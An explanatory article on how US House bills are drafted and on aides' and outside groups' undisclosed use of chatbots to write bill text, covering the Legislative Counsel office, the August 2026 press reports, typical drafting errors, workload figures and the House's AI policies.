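# Undisclosed use of generative AI in drafting bills for the US House of Representatives

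## How a House bill is drafted and who writes it

Members of the US House of Representatives introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, but other people write most of the text. Aides, committee lawyers, federal agencies, lobbyists and campaign groups all supply text, and nonpartisan House lawyers turn much of it into legal language. Some of these people now use generative AI, software such as Claude or ChatGPT that writes text on request, to produce the first draft. Four congressional staffers told Politico in August 2026 that AI use was becoming routine in the House, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, and one staffer said that people who use it tend not to talk about it. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an aide who has AI write legislative materials breaks no law or House rule.

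A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. It uses those patterns to write its answer piece by piece. Citations to statutes have a rigid form (a title number, a section number and lettered paragraphs), so the model can produce one that looks correct even if the section covers something else or doesn't exist. Some chatbots can look up citations, but a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the chatbot did.

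How often this spoils legislative work is hard to determine. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and committees, tried using AI for a related task, summarizing bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards (FedScoop, 2026). Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and the staff to run them, and summarizing a bill is different from drafting one, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how AI performs in drafting.

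AI-drafted text means bill or amendment language whose first version came mainly from a chatbot, even if people edited it later. AI-assisted text means language that an aide wrote personally, using a chatbot only for help such as explaining a statute or tidying a paragraph. Internal disclosure means telling a supervisor, a member or the House's drafting lawyers that AI wrote part of a text. Public disclosure means saying so in a record that anyone can read. The way the House drafts bills makes it easy for an aide to tell the lawyers about AI use without telling the public.

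### From a policy to a text

The House's drafting lawyers, who work in the Office of the Legislative Counsel, prefer to start from a policy rather than a text. Their guide *Before Drafting* advises staff to identify a problem, develop a policy for solving it, work out the details, and ask whether the policy requires legislation before anyone starts writing. The office explained on its website in 2009 that its attorney then mostly asks questions. The attorney has to understand the problem, its factual and legal setting, and what the member wants, and ordinarily consults the member's aides and outside experts to do so.

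The questions matter because small differences in wording make large differences in policy. Wade Ballou, who headed the drafting office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico the example of whether money should be provided as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, as The Next Web relayed. A credit reduces the tax a person owes, while a deduction reduces the income on which the government calculates that tax, so a deduction is worth more to people in higher brackets and nothing to people who owe no tax. If a member asks for "tax relief for caregivers", someone has to notice that the member has not yet chosen between these options.

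In tax law, at least, the order of work began to change long before chatbots. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* traces the change, drawing on interviews with government tax counsel that Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky published in 2019. For much of the postwar period, the principal tax drafter was Ward Hussey, the longtime head of the drafting office. Members and specialist staff first settled the concept of a bill, and Hussey then questioned the staff closely about its ramifications and the alternatives. He and a colleague wrote statutory language only after those discussions. In the mid-1990s, the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee stopped holding purely conceptual sessions and began to require text before debating a bill. More proposals came in from outside groups, and text could now arrive before anyone had fully worked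 out the policy.

On this account, a chatbot may be the end point of a long decline because it turns an idea into bill language in one step, without the questioning in between. TaxProf Blog also allows for a better outcome, in which drafters use the chatbot repeatedly as one participant in the discussion. The history comes from a single field of law with an unusually strong drafting tradition, so it may not fully apply to other fields, such as veterans' benefits.

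### Who may write the first text

Anyone may help draft a House bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), but only a member may introduce it. For this purpose, members include the nonvoting delegates from the District of Columbia and the territories and Puerto Rico's resident commissioner. The report lists many sources of ideas and text for bills, including members, committees and their staff, the White House, executive agencies, states, localities, interest groups, the media and private citizens.

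Federal agencies do a good deal of this work out of public view. When Congress asks for "technical assistance", an agency may respond with a conversation, a memorandum, suggested legislative language or a marked-up copy of the draft, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure. Agencies don't need advance clearance from the White House budget office to provide this assistance.

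Lobbyists and advocacy groups have to go through a member to reach the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which does not serve the public directly and refers people with ideas for legislation to their representative. A trade association that has ChatGPT write a bill would give the text to a member's aide. If the aide passes it on, the drafting lawyers receive it as a request from that member. The aide may not know that a chatbot was involved, and in that case cannot disclose it.

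### What the drafting office does with it

By its own account, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel grew out of an experiment that began in 1916, when a fund at Columbia University offered the House professional drafting help. Middleton Beaman, a Columbia law professor, spent the next two years assisting the Ways and Means Committee. Congress made the service permanent in the Revenue Act of 1918 and gave the House office its own charter in 1970.

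Under that charter, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2022), the office exists to help the House achieve "a clear, faithful, and coherent expression of legislative policies". It may not argue for or against a policy. Any member can ask it to prepare a draft or to give advice on drafts "prepared by others". Congress wrote that phrase more than half a century ago, and it covers a chatbot's draft as well as a lobbyist's. The aide and the attorney may exchange several drafts before the bill is ready, and the attorney may rewrite so much that few of the original sentences survive. If a chatbot wrote the original, the bill is still AI-drafted text by the definition above, although a reader of the final version would have little evidence of it.

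No House rule requires members to use the Office of the Legislative Counsel for a bill, and the Congressional Research Service describes its use as "nearly universal". But a bill can now go through the office without a lawyer reviewing its substance, so invented citations may not be caught. Warren Burke, the current Legislative Counsel, told House appropriators in April 2025 that the office had recently set up its first "formatting only" track. Clients who already have proposed text can ask the office to put it into the proper format without any legal review (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*).

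The track was a sensible response to rising requests, since not every client wanted a full review and it freed attorneys for those who did. Burke did not mention AI when discussing it or say how many bills take this route. Still, it is an obvious path for AI-drafted text, because an aide can have a chatbot write something that looks like a finished bill and ask the office only to format it. The result will look as professional as a bill that an attorney spent a month on. The Research Service called use of the office "nearly universal" in 2023, before Burke announced the track, and the phrase does not describe how thoroughly attorneys review each bill.

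### Confidentiality

The U.S. Code requires the House Office of the Legislative Counsel to maintain an attorney-client relationship in all its communications with any member or committee. The office explained in 2009 that, unless the member or the member's staff agree otherwise, it will not reveal outside the office even that someone made a request.

The office needs the rule because an attorney who has drafted a bill for a committee routinely drafts floor amendments to it for members on every side of the debate. Members would be unlikely to explain their plans to a lawyer who might repeat them to the other side.

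The drafting office's attorneys are probably best placed to recognize AI-drafted text, since they see drafts early and know the statutes they cite. An attorney who finds a citation to a section that doesn't exist can raise it with the aide who sent the draft, but can't tell a reporter, a watchdog group or another member which office it came from. The drafting office can't publish a list of such offices either. It can speak only in general terms, as Burke did in March 2026 when he testified that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", as quoted by The Next Web.

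Burke told the appropriators that a new document system keeps together the client emails and drafts that the office used to store separately. If an aide emailed the office a chatbot's draft, the system would presumably keep it with the attorney's corrections. That would leave a record, but the same confidentiality would cover all of it.

The confidentiality protection belongs to the client, so a member may tell the public that Claude wrote the first draft of a bill. Confidentiality should also make it low-risk for an aide to tell the attorney that a chatbot wrote the definitions, which can save the attorney hours of trying to make sense of them. But a staffer told Politico that AI use still feels taboo, which gives some reason to doubt that many aides do this.

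### Amendments move faster

A member can also change the law by amending someone else's bill, which leaves less time for checking. Committees amend bills at a meeting called a markup. The Rules Committee usually decides which amendments the House will consider on the floor. In both cases, the amendment doesn't need its own bill number or committee referral, and its author has to work to the timetable of the bill it would change.

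The drafting office gives priority to legislation facing imminent markup, floor action or negotiation with the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). By statute, the House's negotiators with the Senate come first, then committees, then members who control time in a floor debate, and individual members last. A new bill from an ordinary member can therefore wait while the office drafts an amendment for the next day's markup. During floor debate, a member who controls time can ask for two of the office's staff to give advice in the chamber.

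Floor amendments are also the one notable exception the service named to the freedom to draft without the office. The Rules Committee stipulated in its guidelines that members should seek the office's help with them. The stated reasons were that the amendment has to fit the latest version of the bill and that the committee has to post the text online. Neither reason concerns who or what wrote the first version.

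The annual defense authorization bill shows how much drafting a single bill can involve. Burke reported that the Armed Services Committee sent the House a 1,008-page text for the 2025 bill. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments with the Rules Committee, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. Burke was describing workload, not AI use. But an error in an adopted amendment is in a bill that has already passed one chamber, whereas most newly introduced bills never get a vote.

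### What the introduced bill records

Once a bill is drafted, its sponsor introduces it by placing it in the "hopper", a wooden box on the House floor, or by emailing it to the clerk's office. A bill placed in the hopper needs the sponsor's original signature, but one submitted electronically does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025). Authorized staff may submit the electronic version. Every bill must come with a short statement of Congress's constitutional authority to enact it, but the statement does not cover who wrote the text.

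The bill then gets a number, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees, normally on the same day. From then on, the bill belongs to the House. The sponsor can't correct any error in it, even with the House's unanimous consent, and has to seek an amendment or introduce a new bill. A false citation in the bill when it is introduced therefore stays in the public text of that version.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026), or H.R. 7226, is a bill from January 2026. Its heading shows that Mr. Moore of Utah introduced it for himself and Mr. Bean of Florida, and that it went to the Committee on the Judiciary and the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Moore is the sponsor and Bean is a cosponsor. A bill can have only one sponsor but any number of cosponsors. The heading does not identify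 who or what wrote the text, whether that was an aide, attorney, agency, outside group or chatbot.

Sponsors often send a "Dear Colleague" letter to other members' offices to seek support for a bill. The letter nearly always names an aide to contact, who may or may not have written the bill.

The House has one label for legislation that began elsewhere. A member who introduces a bill as a courtesy to the president, a constituent or an interest group may mark it "by request", and House rules then require those words to appear in the House Journal and the Congressional Record. According to the Congressional Research Service, the label creates a degree of separation between the sponsor and the text. The label is optional, and it indicates only that somebody else asked for the bill, not who asked or who drafted it.

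## What was reported in August 2026

The public record of a House bill does not show who wrote it, so outsiders depend on people who work on bills and will talk to reporters. Two news organizations published accounts from such people in August 2026. The Washington Post's 13 August investigation covered chatbots in Congress generally. Owen Dahlkamp's 17 August story in Politico covered the drafting office and the poor quality of the text it receives.

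Dahlkamp's sources included eight current and former officials who have worked with the office and four congressional staffers who take part in drafting, according to The Next Web. Several spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to speak on the record, and Burke declined to comment. The sources said that aides and outside groups asked Claude or ChatGPT for bill text, and that drafts reached the office with wrong terms, careless definitions and false citations. One staffer quoted in Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* put much of the blame on organizations outside Congress "going to Claude or ChatGPT to draft the legislative language itself".

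The claim that other outlets repeated most was that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than its attorneys would need to draft it from scratch. Politico attributed this to an anonymous source, whom The Next Web identified as someone who had advised the office on the technology. Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) described the source as someone who advises congressional offices, and Gizmodo credited one of the staffers. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributed the claim to Politico's plural "sources". It appears to be one person's estimate, and that person is probably not one of the attorneys who fix the bills. The Next Web still stated it as fact in its opening lines.

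Politico also reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. But attorneys revise most bills before introduction, so such a bill would be rare even if AI-drafted text were common. And since nobody has to disclose AI use, a bill first drafted with a chatbot could easily have reached a vote without anyone noticing.

### What aides use chatbots for

The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. In the version The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, most of the uses they described have little to do with bill text. A press secretary asked Claude for a list of TV stations and newspapers before a town hall. A subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood of Nebraska asked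 a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes.

Flood's question is an example of AI assistance, and so are most of the uses that trainers hear about. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that teaches congressional staff to use language models, told the Washington Examiner that aides treat the models much like interns. Aides use them to summarize reports, pick out the main points of written testimony and turn legislative text into talking points, none of which adds AI-generated text to a bill.

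A Republican staffer told the Post that he uses Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to write appropriations amendments. Appropriations bills set how much agencies may spend, and many House amendments to them are a line or two long. A typical one identifies a dollar amount by page and line number, reduces it, and increases another amount elsewhere in the bill. A chatbot can easily imitate that form, and an aide can check the result against the bill in a few minutes. If a line number is wrong and nobody checks it, the amendment could take money from the wrong program.

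The number of aides who do the same is unclear. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and roughly half were in use when the Post published its story. That figure covers every kind of office work and leaves out other chatbots, so it is a poor measure of how many aides draft bills with AI. A former senior Republican staffer said his office had subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude and called the result "a free-for-all". The heaviest user of AI for legislation in the Post's story was Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, who uses it for research, speeches, constituent email and writing bills. Her legislature gives its members no full-time staff.

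### Whether they tell anyone

Politico's evidence on disclosure came from a single staffer, who described a taboo around AI and a habit of keeping quiet about using it. The Next Web paraphrased the remark, so the staffer's exact words may have been narrower. The staffer described a general reluctance, and nothing in the accounts of Politico's story suggests that an aide denied using AI when a drafting attorney asked, or that attorneys routinely ask.

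In a clearer case of an aide keeping AI use from a supervisor, the Post found that a Republican press secretary had discovered her press assistant using AI in violation of their office's limits on it. The case involved communications work, but it suggests that supervisors can be unaware of AI use even in offices that restrict it. An aide who hides AI use from a supervisor also seems unlikely to disclose it to the drafting office.

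Other people in the House have been open about using AI. After a stray line from Claude appeared in the summary of her defense amendment, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that most staff use AI. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a large group of House conservatives, presented a budget plan prepared with a tool it called the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The name refers to the Senate's Byrd Rule, which restricts what Congress can put in a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In its summary, the group promoted the bot as a way to help Republicans write text that complied with the rule. People may be more willing to publicize a custom tool than their use of ChatGPT, though one example can't establish that.

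### How an AI draft goes wrong

Ballou's example of the tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant shows how a draft can be wrong without containing any visible mistake. Suppose the member who wants tax relief for caregivers sets it at $1,000, and an aide asks a chatbot for a bill. The chatbot has to choose a legal form, because there is no neutral way to write the provision. The caregiver's benefit depends on that choice:

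| Form of the $1,000 | Benefit to a caregiver taxed at 22% | Benefit to a caregiver who owes no income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, nonrefundable | $1,000 | $0 |
| Credit, refundable | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Deduction | $220 | $0 |
| Exclusion | $220 | $0 |
| Grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A nonrefundable credit is worth the full $1,000 only if the caregiver owes at least that much tax. If the credit is refundable, the government pays out whatever part the caregiver can't use. A $1,000 deduction saves $220 in the 22% bracket, $120 in the 12% bracket and $370 in the 37% bracket. An exclusion leaves money the caregiver receives, such as $1,000 from an employer toward the cost of care, out of taxable income. That also saves $220 in income tax at the 22% rate. A grant is a direct payment, which the table assumes is tax-free, and the bill then needs an agency to run the program and money to fund it.

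If the chatbot writes a $1,000 deduction when the member intended a $1,000 credit, each caregiver in the 22% bracket gets $780 less. With a million such caregivers, the credit would cost the government $1 billion and the deduction $220 million. The text could still have correct grammar, a correct citation to the tax code and a sensible effective date.

Definitions can cause similar problems. A person who works with the office told Politico about bills that define "State" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program. The definition may be pages away from the program, so an attorney could read the whole section on who may apply for money and see nothing wrong with "a State may apply". The mistake becomes apparent only when someone compares the definition with the list of places the member meant to help.

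Citations matter because many bills work by editing existing law. A bill might instruct that a subsection "is amended by striking '30 days' and inserting '60 days'". If the subsection doesn't exist, or doesn't contain the words "30 days", the instruction has nothing to change. If the chatbot cites a real subsection that contains "30 days" but concerns a different deadline, the bill changes the wrong law. The second error is more dangerous because the citation passes a quick check. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the drafting office, told Politico that incorrect references were "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system". Nobody has counted such errors, so "thousands" was a warning rather than a measured figure.

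Software can catch some of these errors. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the U.S. Code and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, so it should catch an amendment to a subsection that doesn't exist. It can't detect that a valid deduction should have been a credit, because the member's intention isn't in the text. The House already had the suite when Burke testified in April 2025, more than a year before the Politico story, although Engadget presented it as part of the office's response to AI-drafted bills.

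### Why the origin of a draft matters

If an aide submits a bill containing a tax deduction without mentioning that ChatGPT wrote the text, the attorney may assume that the member's staff considered the alternatives and chose a deduction. The attorney would then reasonably start by checking the deduction's place in the tax code, its cross-references and its effective date, even though nobody had chosen a deduction. Knowing that ChatGPT wrote the text would give the attorney reason to check first whether the member wants a deduction at all.

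The problem is worse when a draft is polished. When an inexperienced person writes clumsy sentences, the attorney can tell that the policy may also need work. A chatbot's draft can have the numbering, headings and vocabulary of a finished bill even when the policy has barely been thought through.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI changes much is that first drafts were often weak before it. TaxProf Blog points out that congressional staff were getting distinctions like Ballou's wrong well before generative AI. So it may be fairer to compare a chatbot with an inexperienced aide than with an experienced attorney. But if an attorney asks why a draft uses a deduction, an aide who wrote it will usually have a reason, even if it's a bad one, while an aide who pasted it from a chatbot may not.

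Pitsuriak relayed in *In the US, congressmen are massively using artificial intelligence to generate bills* that, according to Politico's sources, people who bring the drafts often can't explain clearly what result they want. A likely cause, included in Engadget's account, is that an aide who has AI write a proposal no longer has to learn the issue as deeply. Writing a bill, even badly, forces a person to notice some of the choices in it. If that is the cause, careful editing by the attorney solves only part of the problem, because the office also has to help the aide work out the policy.

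### What repair costs

The anonymous source's claim that correcting a chatbot's complete draft can take longer than starting from scratch is plausible for a bad draft of a complicated bill, but much less plausible for a one-line change to an appropriation. Suppose, for illustration, that an attorney would need ten hours to question an aide and write a bill from scratch. If reading the chatbot's version and checking its citations takes four hours, the draft saves time only if it spares the attorney more than four of the original ten. The attorney will still have to question the aide if the aide never settled the policy, and will have to rewrite most of the bill if the answers show that it needs a different structure.

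Burke partially supported the claim on the record. In March 2026 testimony, Burke wrote that text from outside entities, whether produced by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise, according to The Next Web. Because Burke heads the office, this statement deserves more weight than an anonymous estimate. But it doesn't single out AI, and drafts written by outside lawyers can also fail to fit existing law.

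The other named critics know the subject well but don't currently repair bills for the office. Ballou left in 2024, before some of the better models were released. Hershowitz has helped bring technology into the legislative process, and Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus helped design the Comparative Print Suite. Their experience makes their views on where general chatbots fail useful, but people who build specialized tools may also be inclined to think general ones aren't enough.

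Lee told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI, while the drafting office's attorneys can't use commercially available AI. This imbalance could add to the attorneys' workload, because an outside group can produce a long bill in minutes and attorneys then have to check it largely by hand. This may be changing, as a group of the office's staff is evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

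### How much work the office has

The office was busy well before the August reports. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), it prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. At least 65% of the bills it prepared were therefore never introduced. A member may drop an idea, fail to find cosponsors or decide to offer the text as an amendment. Any study of AI use that looked only at introduced bills would miss most of the drafts the attorneys work on.

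The office also prepared 21,484 amendments in that Congress, 46% more than in the 114th, which ended in January 2017. Bills and amendments together came to nearly 52,000 documents. Burke's April 2025 figures list 68 attorneys for the second half of the period, so each would have handled about 380 documents a year, or more than one per calendar day. The documents range from a single line to hundreds of pages, but the average workload leaves little time to investigate where a text came from.

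The office has hired quickly in response. It had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 73 in April 2025, and The Next Web reported a figure of 78 from Burke's March 2026 testimony. Burke attended the House budget hearing on 17 March, where subcommittee chairman David Valadao introduced the witnesses (*Valadao Remarks at Budget Hearing on House of Representatives*, 2026). The office's budget request rose 20%, from $15.3 million for fiscal year 2025 (*Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*, 2024) to the $18.4 million Burke requested a year later.

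The new attorneys have much less experience, and average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. Over the same period, the share of attorneys with 30 or more years of service fell from 19% to 9%. The share with less than ten years rose from 40% to 56%, and reached 58% by March 2026. Experience seems especially important for checking AI-drafted text, since an attorney who has worked on veterans' law for 20 years is more likely to notice that a plausible section number is wrong.

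### Where the 72% came from

Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, and other outlets repeated it. The figure comes from Burke's April 2025 testimony and compares only the first 60 days of the current Congress, the 119th, with the same period of the previous one. Gizmodo left out the 60-day limit and wrote that requests "were up 72% in 2025 compared to two years earlier".

In March 2026 Burke gave totals for the first 13 months of each Congress, and the increase was down to 5.7%. Subtracting the first 60 days from those totals shows what happened in between:

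| Requests to the drafting office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If Burke counted requests the same way both times, the office received fewer requests after the opening rush than it had two years earlier. The 72% increase seems mostly to reflect members sending in requests sooner. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so members begin each new one by reviving old proposals, and many may have done so faster in 2025. The number of bills introduced in those 60 days also rose, by 39%.

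This is fairly good evidence that chatbots had not flooded the office with additional requests by early 2026. It is weaker evidence that they had not made the work harder, because an aide who would once have sent a one-paragraph idea might now send a 30-page draft, and the office would count either as one request. The totals also stop about six months before the Politico story, so they don't include any surge during the spring and summer. Burke's warning in March that the office was "bracing" for AI was a forecast. No published count of requests or hours separates AI-drafted text from the rest.

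### Other causes of the strain

Much of the growth in the number of bills came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, about five weeks before the 117th Congress ended. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress, 9,709 in the 117th (an increase of 49%) and 10,564 in the 118th, so nearly four-fifths of the rise had happened by the end of the 117th.

Hiring can temporarily slow the office down. Burke described a "training bottleneck", in which the attorneys with expertise in an area of law must also train newcomers in it. The office planned to hire 11 attorneys in fiscal year 2025, up from the usual four to six. Four of the 11 had worked there before and could start at once, but the others needed training from the attorneys with the longest backlogs. Experienced drafters might therefore have had less time for each bill even if the bills had stayed the same.

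Some of the trouble that Politico's sources attribute to AI may come from the inexperience that leads aides to use it. Inexperienced aides are more likely to send the office confused requests and, now, more likely to need a chatbot's help. Burke told the appropriators that high staff turnover made it especially important to teach aides how to understand legislation, but that the office's workload left too little time to do so. In tax law, there is evidence of a longer decline in expertise. TaxProf Blog cites research by George Yin, who found that the number of committee staff fell after Republicans took control of Congress in the 1994 elections, particularly on Ways and Means.

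## House rules and guidance for staff

The House has had rules on chatbots since June 2023, more than three years before Politico's story. Most cover which products staff may use and what information they may enter, and few cover the text a chatbot produces or what aides must tell others about it.

The main policy, HITPOL 8, is not public. House staff can read it on HouseNet, the chamber's internal website, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Everyone else has to rely on the Committee on House Administration's summaries and on The Washington Post and the POPVOX Foundation, both of which reviewed internal documents.

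### Limits on what staff could enter in 2023

In January 2023, before the House had approved any chatbot, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced what the Committee on House Administration later described as the first federal legislation written by AI. Lieu disclosed the AI's role in a press release at the time, though no House rule required him to.

The committee approved ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot, in June 2023. In testimony for the Chief Administrative Officer, Clocker (2024) explained that the House had first secured changes to the product's terms and conditions. Staff could use ChatGPT Plus "for research and evaluation only", could not make it part of their regular work, and had to keep to nonsensitive data, according to The Post Millennial's *Congress restricts staff usage of ChatGPT citing privacy concerns*. The notice to staff told them, for example, not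 to paste in blocks of text that were not already public.

The House Digital Service, a team under the Chief Administrative Officer, told offices to treat anything they shared with a chatbot as a public release, because the tool might later repeat parts of a draft bill to other users. Its guidance said offices "must not share" internal documents with AI tools and listed draft legislation as the first example. *Unleashing Efficiency*, by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduced the guidance's advice on risks word for word.

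The rule restricted what aides could enter into ChatGPT, but not what they could ask it to write. An aide who pasted in a member's draft and asked ChatGPT to correct the definitions would have broken the rule. An aide who typed "write a bill creating a $1,000 tax credit for caregivers" would have received a complete bill without sharing a draft. The guidance was therefore a bigger obstacle to editing a bill with AI than to having AI write one, although the "research and evaluation" condition should have kept either from becoming routine.

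The guidance also advised offices to edit AI-generated drafts heavily to preserve the member's voice. This is sensible for a speech, but it also removes signs that a chatbot wrote the first draft. The published advice on risks included no request for staff to record that a chatbot had written it.

The House gave AI licenses to only 200 staffers, but internal scans of its network traffic suggested that up to a quarter of all staff regularly used generative AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation.

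By December 2023, the Committee on House Administration was listing bill drafting among the House's uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), a series of progress reports that continued through 2024. For bills, the list mentioned only correcting grammar, refining drafts and summarizing, but for talking points and other outside messaging it included first drafts. The committee apparently saw AI as a tool for editing bills, not writing them. But staff can't use a tool to refine a draft without giving it the draft, which the Digital Service's guidance had told offices not to do. The listed use was consistent with that guidance only if staff were working on bills that were already public or using a tool the guidance did not cover.

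The 200 staffers got their ChatGPT Plus licenses in exchange for telling the Chief Administrative Officer how they used them. In February 2024 the officer stopped paying for the licenses and left interested offices to buy their own. The Committee on House Administration reported that the change freed users from "a mandatory reporting requirement" and that the officer hoped it would increase use. That requirement was the closest the House is known to have come to compulsory internal disclosure. The program seems to have collected general experiences and types of use, so it probably would not have produced a list of bills that ChatGPT had helped write.

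### The 2024 guardrails

On 19 March 2024 the committee held a private meeting on how much authority the House might give to AI. Four outside experts took part, along with the House's senior officers and the Legislative Counsel, who heads the drafting office. The committee then published five "guardrails", general principles that call for human oversight, clear policies, testing before use, transparency, and training.

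The transparency guardrail contains the most direct official statement on disclosing AI use in bills. It reads in part: "There should be considerations for disclosing when AI has contributed to legislative drafting". The word "contributed" is broad enough to cover an aide who only used Claude to tidy a paragraph. "Considerations" is so weak that an office could consider disclosure, decide against it, and still have followed the guardrail. The sentence also does not specify who would disclose, or whether they would tell a supervisor, the drafting office or the public.

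The Committee on House Administration followed its own advice in the report that announced the guardrails. In a 33-word footnote labeled "AI Disclosure," it explained that people had written the early drafts, an AI tool had helped with clarity and brevity partway through, and people had handled the later reviews and approvals. The footnote is more useful than a bare statement that the committee used AI, because it identifies the stage at which it did so. A staff member could use a note of the same length to tell a drafting attorney that Claude wrote the first version of a bill and that nobody has checked the citations.

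The guardrails first had a practical effect on purchasing, when the committee added them to its approval forms for new software between April and June 2024. Because the forms cover products, the committee can use them to keep unsafe tools out of the House, but not to find out which bills an approved tool helped to write. For members' and committees' own work, the committee kept the guardrails general and left offices to apply them independently.

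The House has separate standards for members' official communications to constituents. In March 2024 these did not require members to disclose AI-generated information either, although the House Communications Standards Commission had approved a review of the standards that AI might affect.

### HITPOL 8

The Committee on House Administration asked the Chief Administrative Officer for an AI policy in August 2023 and received a formal version in late June 2024. The policy, HITPOL 8, took effect on 28 August, according to an ExecutiveGov report based on an official fact sheet. The committee's announcement three weeks later, *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), described the policy as a foundation that the House would build on.

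The committee's final report for that Congress described HITPOL 8 in general terms, saying that it sets out principles, defines permitted and prohibited uses, and requires users to protect House data. The committee planned to review the policy at least once each annual session. The House could have changed it since 2024 without outsiders seeing the new wording, so early descriptions may not match the version in force in August 2026.

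HITPOL 8 also ties approval to particular uses. The Chief Administrative Officer reviews a tool for a specific purpose, and the committee then decides whether to approve it, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024). Whether House staff may use Claude therefore depends on what they want to do with it. The Chief Administrative Officer keeps a list of reviewed uses, but only for House staff.

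The most detailed public account of how the policy sorts these uses comes from the POPVOX Foundation. The New York Times reported it in March 2026, in a story that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. Staff may generally use AI for work that involves no sensitive information, stays inside the office and plays no part in major decisions. More sophisticated uses, such as letters to constituents and talking points for a member, need a manager's approval. The story did not say which group bill drafting belongs to. Judging from these examples, it seems closer to the second, since a bill leaves the office and may become law.

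Five months later, the Post reported that current guidance barred staff from entering sensitive material, such as constituent information, into AI tools and from using AI to generate deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Of these prohibitions, only the last is specifically about bills.

### The January 2025 order

The House formally supported AI drafting tools on 3 January 2025, when it adopted H.Res. 5, the resolution that sets its rules for the current Congress (2025 and 2026). The resolution includes "separate orders", which have the same force as House rules but expire with the Congress unless the House provides otherwise.

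One of these orders directs the committee, the Clerk, the Chief Administrative Officer and other officials to continue bringing AI into the House's work, following the priorities in HITPOL 8. According to the Congressional Research Service, these priorities include advancing AI tools that make the House more efficient at "legislative drafting, analysis, and comparative assessments of legislative texts".

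The order officially encourages the use of AI in drafting, but its instructions are for the officials who buy, build and approve software. It neither directs aides to have ChatGPT write their bills nor overrides the limits in HITPOL 8. The Comparative Print Suite would satisfy the order at least as well as a chatbot.

The same order directs officials to incorporate the principles and guardrails listed in HITPOL 8. These probably include the 2024 guardrail on transparency, because the Chief Administrative Officer revised the draft policy to match the guardrails, but only the internal text could confirm it. If they do, the House has directed its officers to pursue faster drafting with AI and to consider disclosing its use.

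### What "finalizing legislation" leaves open

The Post interpreted the ban to mean that aides can use AI while drafting a bill, as long as AI is not "the last hand" on the text. On that reading, AI-drafted text is allowed if a person works on it afterward, but it is unclear how much work is required.

The clearest violation would be for an aide to submit a bill for introduction that Claude wrote and the aide never read. The case is harder to classify if the aide reads every line but changes nothing, because a person has approved the bill even though Claude wrote all of it. Another aide might change only the bill's short title, making the last edit without checking whether the bill should contain a tax credit or a deduction.

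A bill that takes the drafting office's "formatting only" track is a similar case, because people handle the text after the chatbot produces it but no attorney reviews its substance. The bill complies if "finalizing" means making the last change, but if it means deciding that the text is legally sound, the aide or the member has to make that decision and may not be able to.

The guardrail on human oversight supports a stricter reading of "finalizing." It requires significant decisions to rest with human experts who can interpret the AI's output and understand its limitations. An aide who can't explain why a bill uses a deduction has not provided much oversight by that standard. But the guardrails are general principles, and the House has not published a definition of "finalizing" that adopts them.

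In practice, the ban probably affects few bills. Nearly all bills go through the drafting office, so a person almost always works on any text a chatbot has generated. The ban could matter more for a short amendment that an aide writes with Copilot just before a committee meeting, if "legislation" includes amendments.

The ban does not cover summaries, because they are not legislation, even though a busy colleague may read a summary instead of the amendment. The summary of Representative Luna's defense amendment included a stray line from Claude, which shows that nobody had edited at least part of the text, but the Post concluded that Luna's staffer had broken no House rule.

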